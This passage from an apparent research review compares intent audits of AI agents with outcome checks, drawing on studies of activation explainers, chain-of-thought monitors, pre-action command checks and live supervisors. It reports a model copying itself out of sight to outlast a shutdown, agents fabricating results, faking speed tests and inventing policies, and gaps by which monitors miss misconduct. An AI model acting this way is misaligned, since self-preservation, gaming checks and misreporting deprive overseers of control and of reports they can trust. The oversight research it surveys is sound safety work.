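An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's best descriptions of the text and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, their reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims (down from 21% before reinforcement learning) and 0.7% of the second's were plausible. Both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text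 correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than either, although its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

Researchers have begun to change the training objective. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training on Qwen3-8B in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA avoided false claims mostly by becoming vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) train the verbalizer on how well its text narrows down the possible activations, instead of on one reconstructed vector. This curbed the growth of false claims during training in three families of open models.

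### Do the explanations help to predict behaviour?

An auditor who has correctly identified why a model did something should be able to predict what would have made it act differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, including Marks, used this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) to test NLAs and two other tools that read activations.

An automated system looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, edited the prompts, and sampled 30 new responses to measure the effect of each edit. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function because the function's parameters were misleadingly named "min" and "max". Renaming them changed how often the error occurred.

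In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 then had to judge whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. Claude always saw the original transcript, and in some conditions it could also use one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

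The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The NLA helped with the random-number function, but in other cases its text left out the cause or gave the wrong one.

Most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones auditors worry about, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a complex motive might leave a clearer trace. But Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. This applies even to statements that seem to describe only a model's beliefs. For example, "The model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. Karvonen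 and colleagues also warn that auditors often take readings after the model has acted, when a trace of deception may reflect what it has just done rather than what it set out to do.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

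There is little evidence so far that these tools can detect execution errors. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested a related kind of model that answers questions about activations. This model gave the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem when asked to predict the answer before the target model had written any of it. Similarly, when Gemma 3 27B got easy competition problems wrong without written reasoning, its NLA's text rarely (about 6% of the time) included any hint of a mistake that might explain the answer.

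## Combining intent audits with checks on outcomes

An intent audit gives evidence about what a model is trying to do. An outcome check evaluates the work itself, for example by running tests, checking a proof, measuring a result or asking an expert to review it. Work can pass either one and fail the other.

### Four combinations of intent and outcome

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up the program that calculates its customers' bills. Four things could happen:

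| What the agent tries to do | What happens | Which check catches the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the program | The program runs faster and the bills are right | There is no problem to catch |
| Speed up the program | A rounding mistake makes some bills wrong | Outcome check |
| Make the speed test show a false time | The trick fails, but a side edit makes the program faster | Intent audit |
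| Make the speed test show a false time | The program stays slow | Intent audit, or an outcome check that measures speed independently |

In the second case, even a perfect intent audit would pass the agent. In the third, the company gets what it wanted, but the agent may try the same trick again and succeed. In the fourth, the obvious outcome check is the speed test, which the agent has tampered with.

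An auditor cannot tell the second case from the fourth by a bad result alone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time. Großmann also points out that if nobody fixes the intended goal in advance, people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. The auditor therefore needs to write down what the model is supposed to be trying to do before seeing the result.

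A harmless result is weak evidence of good intent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a language model called Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace, where the copy could complete the job, and told nobody. Several other models got a clean score on the same kind of test, but their transcripts showed that they hadn't noticed the shutdown would interrupt them. An intent audit of those runs would probably have found nothing either, because a model that hasn't noticed a problem has no plan for dealing with it. Neither the score nor the audit would show what those models would do if they noticed.

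### How much harm an intent audit prevents

Suppose a model takes 1,000 actions. Ten of them have a bad aim, and all ten do harm. The other 990 have a good aim, but 99 of those fail because of errors. A perfect intent audit would block only the ten with a bad aim, so it would prevent 10 of the 109 bad outcomes, or about 9%.

Now suppose that each bad-aim action does 100 units of harm and each honest failure does one. The total is 10 × 100 + 99 = 1,099 units, and the same audit prevents 1,000 of them, or about 91%.

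In general, if b is the number of harmful actions with a bad aim, h the number of honest failures, and r the harm of a bad-aim action relative to an honest failure, then

share of harm prevented = b × r / (b × r + h)

The audit prevents half the harm when r = h / b, which is 9.9 in this example.

An outcome check has a different profile. Suppose it catches 66 of the 99 honest failures but only two of the ten bad-aim actions, because a model with a bad aim may choose harms that the check can't detect. The two checks then compare like this:

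| Check | Bad outcomes prevented | Share of harm prevented if r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect intent audit | 10 of 109 (9%) | 91% |
| Outcome check | 68 of 109 (62%) | 24% |
| Both | 76 of 109 (70%) | 97% |

Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches is about these quantities. Someone who expects bad aims to cause disasters and honest mistakes to cause mostly small losses should put intent audits first. But critics of Christiano's definition pointed out that honest mistakes can be catastrophic too. If one of the 99 honest failures did as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, total harm would rise to 2,098 units and the perfect audit would prevent only 48% of it.

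Nobody has good measurements of b or r for deployed models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why Claude Code, its coding agent, might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in a file or web page, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it had not seen the last of these in practice. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, documented 44 incidents in which agents inside AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Because this is a count of incidents and not a rate, it doesn't settle how common bad aims are.

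The value of b also depends on what counts as a bad aim. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but might use a password it happened to find. An audit for hostile intent would pass this agent, while one that checks whether the agent intends to stay within its permissions might not.

Severity is just as uncertain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a model graded coding sessions on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Such grades could help estimate r, but the model would also have to grade whether the harm came from an honest mistake or a bad aim, which it did not do in this study.

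Real intent audits are also far from perfect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role with the same weights. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on five tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. A model that read only the transcript scored 0.828, and a tool that answers questions about activations scored 0.796.

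Even at 0.907, reviewers in the invented example would have a lot of work. If the scores of good-aim and bad-aim actions follow bell curves of equal width, catching eight of the ten bad-aim actions would also mean flagging about 150 of the other 990. Only about one in every 20 flagged actions would have a bad aim.

### What outcome checks can and cannot judge

A proof checker makes a model's intent almost irrelevant, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim.

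Software tests are weaker because they can cover many cases and still miss a fault. For that reason, *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) groups them with clinical trials and crash statistics as empirical checks. For decisions like hiring or sentencing, the available checks are mostly institutional, such as reviews and appeals.

Sometimes a good check exists but nobody uses it in time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media. The same paper notes that in early 2026, roughly one in 277 biomedical articles cited a work that did not exist. Anyone could have caught these errors by looking up the source. Researchers most want cognition-based oversight for cases that are much harder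 to check, such as a research strategy that no reviewer understands or a policy whose effects will take 20 years to appear.

An outcome check can also pass work that succeeded by improper means. Many tests of customer-service agents mainly check whether the database ends in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 reached that state when handling flight bookings and retail orders. It used the company's written policy to check what each agent read, what it told the customer and what it did.

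Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as stating a policy that did not exist or ignoring something the customer had asked for. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four of its attempts. When the researchers also required every attempt to be free of violations, no model exceeded 24% in either domain. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so the exact figures depend on its judgement, although the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand. They found that some successes were accidental, caused by flaws in the benchmark and its simulated customers.

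*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, for example by skipping a required tool and risking a wrong calculation.

These violations don't necessarily come from a bad aim. An agent that invents a refund policy may have made a mistake, so it could pass an intent audit too. To catch such cases, an overseer has to check the procedure as well as the aim and the result.

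### Stepping in before an irreversible action

If an action can't be undone, an intent audit or outcome check that runs afterwards can only help prevent the next one. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews the company's coding agents' reasoning and tool use after their sessions end. The monitor could detect that an agent meant to delete a database, but not in time to save the data.

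Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check risky actions before they run. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that look dangerous and that the user has not authorised. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

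This kind of check assesses what a command is likely to do and whether the user asked for that, rather than the agent's aim or the finished work. Anthropic describes it as complementary to monitoring the chain of thought. It can stop a model that hides its reasoning, and chain-of-thought monitoring can catch one whose actions look harmless.

Adding a second check helps only if it catches things the first one misses. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped only six that the automatic check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers were also less careful later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50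 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person who has to approve every action will notice a bad one.

### How well live supervisors prevent failures

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured whether a supervising model can prevent failures by changing an agent's action at the right moment. The agents were small models that issued refunds, cancelled orders and handled product recalls in the simulated back office of an online shop. They were not trying to do anything wrong, so a perfect intent audit would have passed every run.

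The supervisor followed a recorded run and, before each irreversible action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, it could let the action go ahead or replace it with another. It could step in only once, and it didn't know whether the run would fail. To measure the effect, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own:

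effect = success rate with the supervisor's action − success rate with the agent's original action

The second term matters because an agent may succeed on another attempt without any help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random points and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the second term, a supervisor could have received credit for those successes.

The test used 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded:

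| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Average effect on failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

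All five supervisors stepped in on almost every failing run and left most of the others alone, but they were much less successful at preventing the failures. This was partly because a run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so a supervisor could detect a problem and still step in at the wrong moment or make the wrong correction.

GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole record of a run and knew that the run had failed, but by 30.6 points when it supervised live. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent look something up instead of correcting the agent's action. It also tended to step in early, which gave the agent time to make the same mistake later. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the roles. Skill at explaining failures is therefore not a reliable guide to skill at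 preventing them, though the evidence for a gap comes from one model.

The supervisors' ability to tell failing runs from successful ones may not carry over to ordinary use. Most of the successful runs came from one stronger agent and all the failures came from three weaker ones, so a supervisor could in principle have relied on recognising the agent's style. The false alarms don't suggest that this happened, since they were more common on the stronger agent's runs than on the weaker agents' successful runs.

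The researchers also kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from when it restarted. The results therefore apply to mistakes that an agent tends to repeat, and much less to random slips. Because 71% of the runs were failures, a supervisor that intervened readily would usually have been right. If only one run in ten failed and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the same rates, a little over half of its interventions would be on runs that were going to fail.

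### Approving a particular use

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators and companies should approve a particular use of a model, not the model in general. One reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

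Their proposal, calibrated verification, has six requirements:

- The approval covers a defined use.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors performance after release.
- A named person or organisation is accountable.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- The approval can be withdrawn.

Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

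score = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A deployment that meets five of the six requirements has an average of 0.83 but an overall score of 0, so it does not get approval. This is a demanding standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

The proposal does not require anyone to explain how the model works. Konrad and colleagues use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that such an explanation should decide whether a system can be deployed. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains make each decision. They rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence. An explanation is unnecessary if people can check the outputs independently, and having one doesn't remove the need to monitor the system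 and be able to withdraw it.

One objection is that a deceptive model might pass every external check, so inspectors have to look inside. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence may be the most direct sign of a deceptive aim. They reply that understanding a model doesn't provide control over it, and cite the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported between a medical model's internal knowledge and its behaviour. This reply is weak, even apart from the problems with that figure, because the experiment was about correcting errors by steering. A developer who discovers a deceptive aim can refuse to release the model without knowing how to correct it.

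The comparison with surgeons also has limits. Hospitals can assume that a surgeon who did well in supervised practice will usually behave similarly afterwards, but a model might recognise a test and behave differently. This is a reason to add an intent audit to the other checks, but not to replace them with it, because even a perfect audit would miss honest errors.

For work that nobody can check, Konrad and colleagues would not approve a model for autonomous use, but they would let it advise a named person who remains accountable. Naming someone makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the person can recognise bad advice.

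### Predictions as a test of interpretations

An intent audit also needs checking, since the auditor may have misunderstood what a feature or a probe detects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interpretation should count as an evaluation of a model only if a test could prove it wrong, other researchers can reproduce it under changed conditions, and it predicts what the model will do in new situations, including where the model will fail.

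They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose a neuron leads the model to choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which. The two interpretations predict different translations for female doctors and for men with other jobs, so researchers can test them on sentences about these people.

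The reading of the gender classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* meets the third standard on a small scale, because it showed which people the classifier would misclassify. The tools tested in *Would This Change Your Answer?* did not meet it. Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, by their own judgement rather than by measurement, and conclude that none currently meets all three standards.

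A successful prediction supports only the kind of claim it tests, so correctly predicting a model's tool calls is no evidence about whether those calls will achieve anything.

### Faithful reasoning and useful monitoring

The same problem arises for audits of a model's chain of thought. Such an audit may depend on two assumptions: that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and that a monitor can use the text to spot problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases with evidence for one assumption but not the other.

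The first study had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Removing a direction associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the stated reasoning corresponded to something that influenced the verdict.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution, but its grades matched the human grades only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden null characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but the claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text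 all stop at the same null character. Across the three models tested, the jury graded only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In the second study, factual questions included a false statement that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether this statement had changed the model's answer in all 22 selected cases. But comparing the final answer with the correct one would have worked equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning text was useful. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the network responsible for the change also failed.

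Li and colleagues therefore propose listing the links that each claim about oversight depends on, such as the link from the model's computation to its written reasoning. Researchers would mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim with an unsupported link would fail, and one with an assumed link would hold only if the assumption is true.

### What a report on an intent audit should state

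*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit report give its scope, how much confidence its conclusions deserve, the reasoning behind them and the conditions under which they hold. For an intent audit, readers need four more specific pieces of information. The table shows what they might look like for the agent that speeds up the billing program, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
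|---|---|
| Property read | Whether the agent is about to alter the speed test, according to a probe at the end of the prompt. The AUROC is 0.94 on new projects, compared with 0.81 for a predictor that reads only the prompt. |
| Causal test | Steering along the probe's direction raises the share of runs that alter the test from 5% to 38%. An equally strong random direction raises it to 6%. |
| Success rate given the reading | When the probe predicts that the agent will leave the test alone, 360 of 500 runs (72%) produce a faster program with correct bills. |
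| Outcome check | The company compares 10,000 bills with those from the old program and measures the speed on a computer that the agent can't access. |

The first two items are evidence that the probe detects something the agent acts on. They don't show that the agent's work can be trusted, and a reader who saw only the 0.94 might mistake it for the chance of success.

The report should also give the success rate across all runs, regardless of the reading. If every run that alters the test fails and the probe makes no mistakes, that rate is 0.95 × 72%, or about 68%. A reassuring reading then raises the forecast by only four points, and 28% of the runs that pass the audit still fail.

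The description of the outcome check should state what the check doesn't cover. Here, a comparison with old bills would not reveal a mistake in a discount that starts next month. The company would also have to measure the 72% again if it changed the model or gave the agent a different program to work on.
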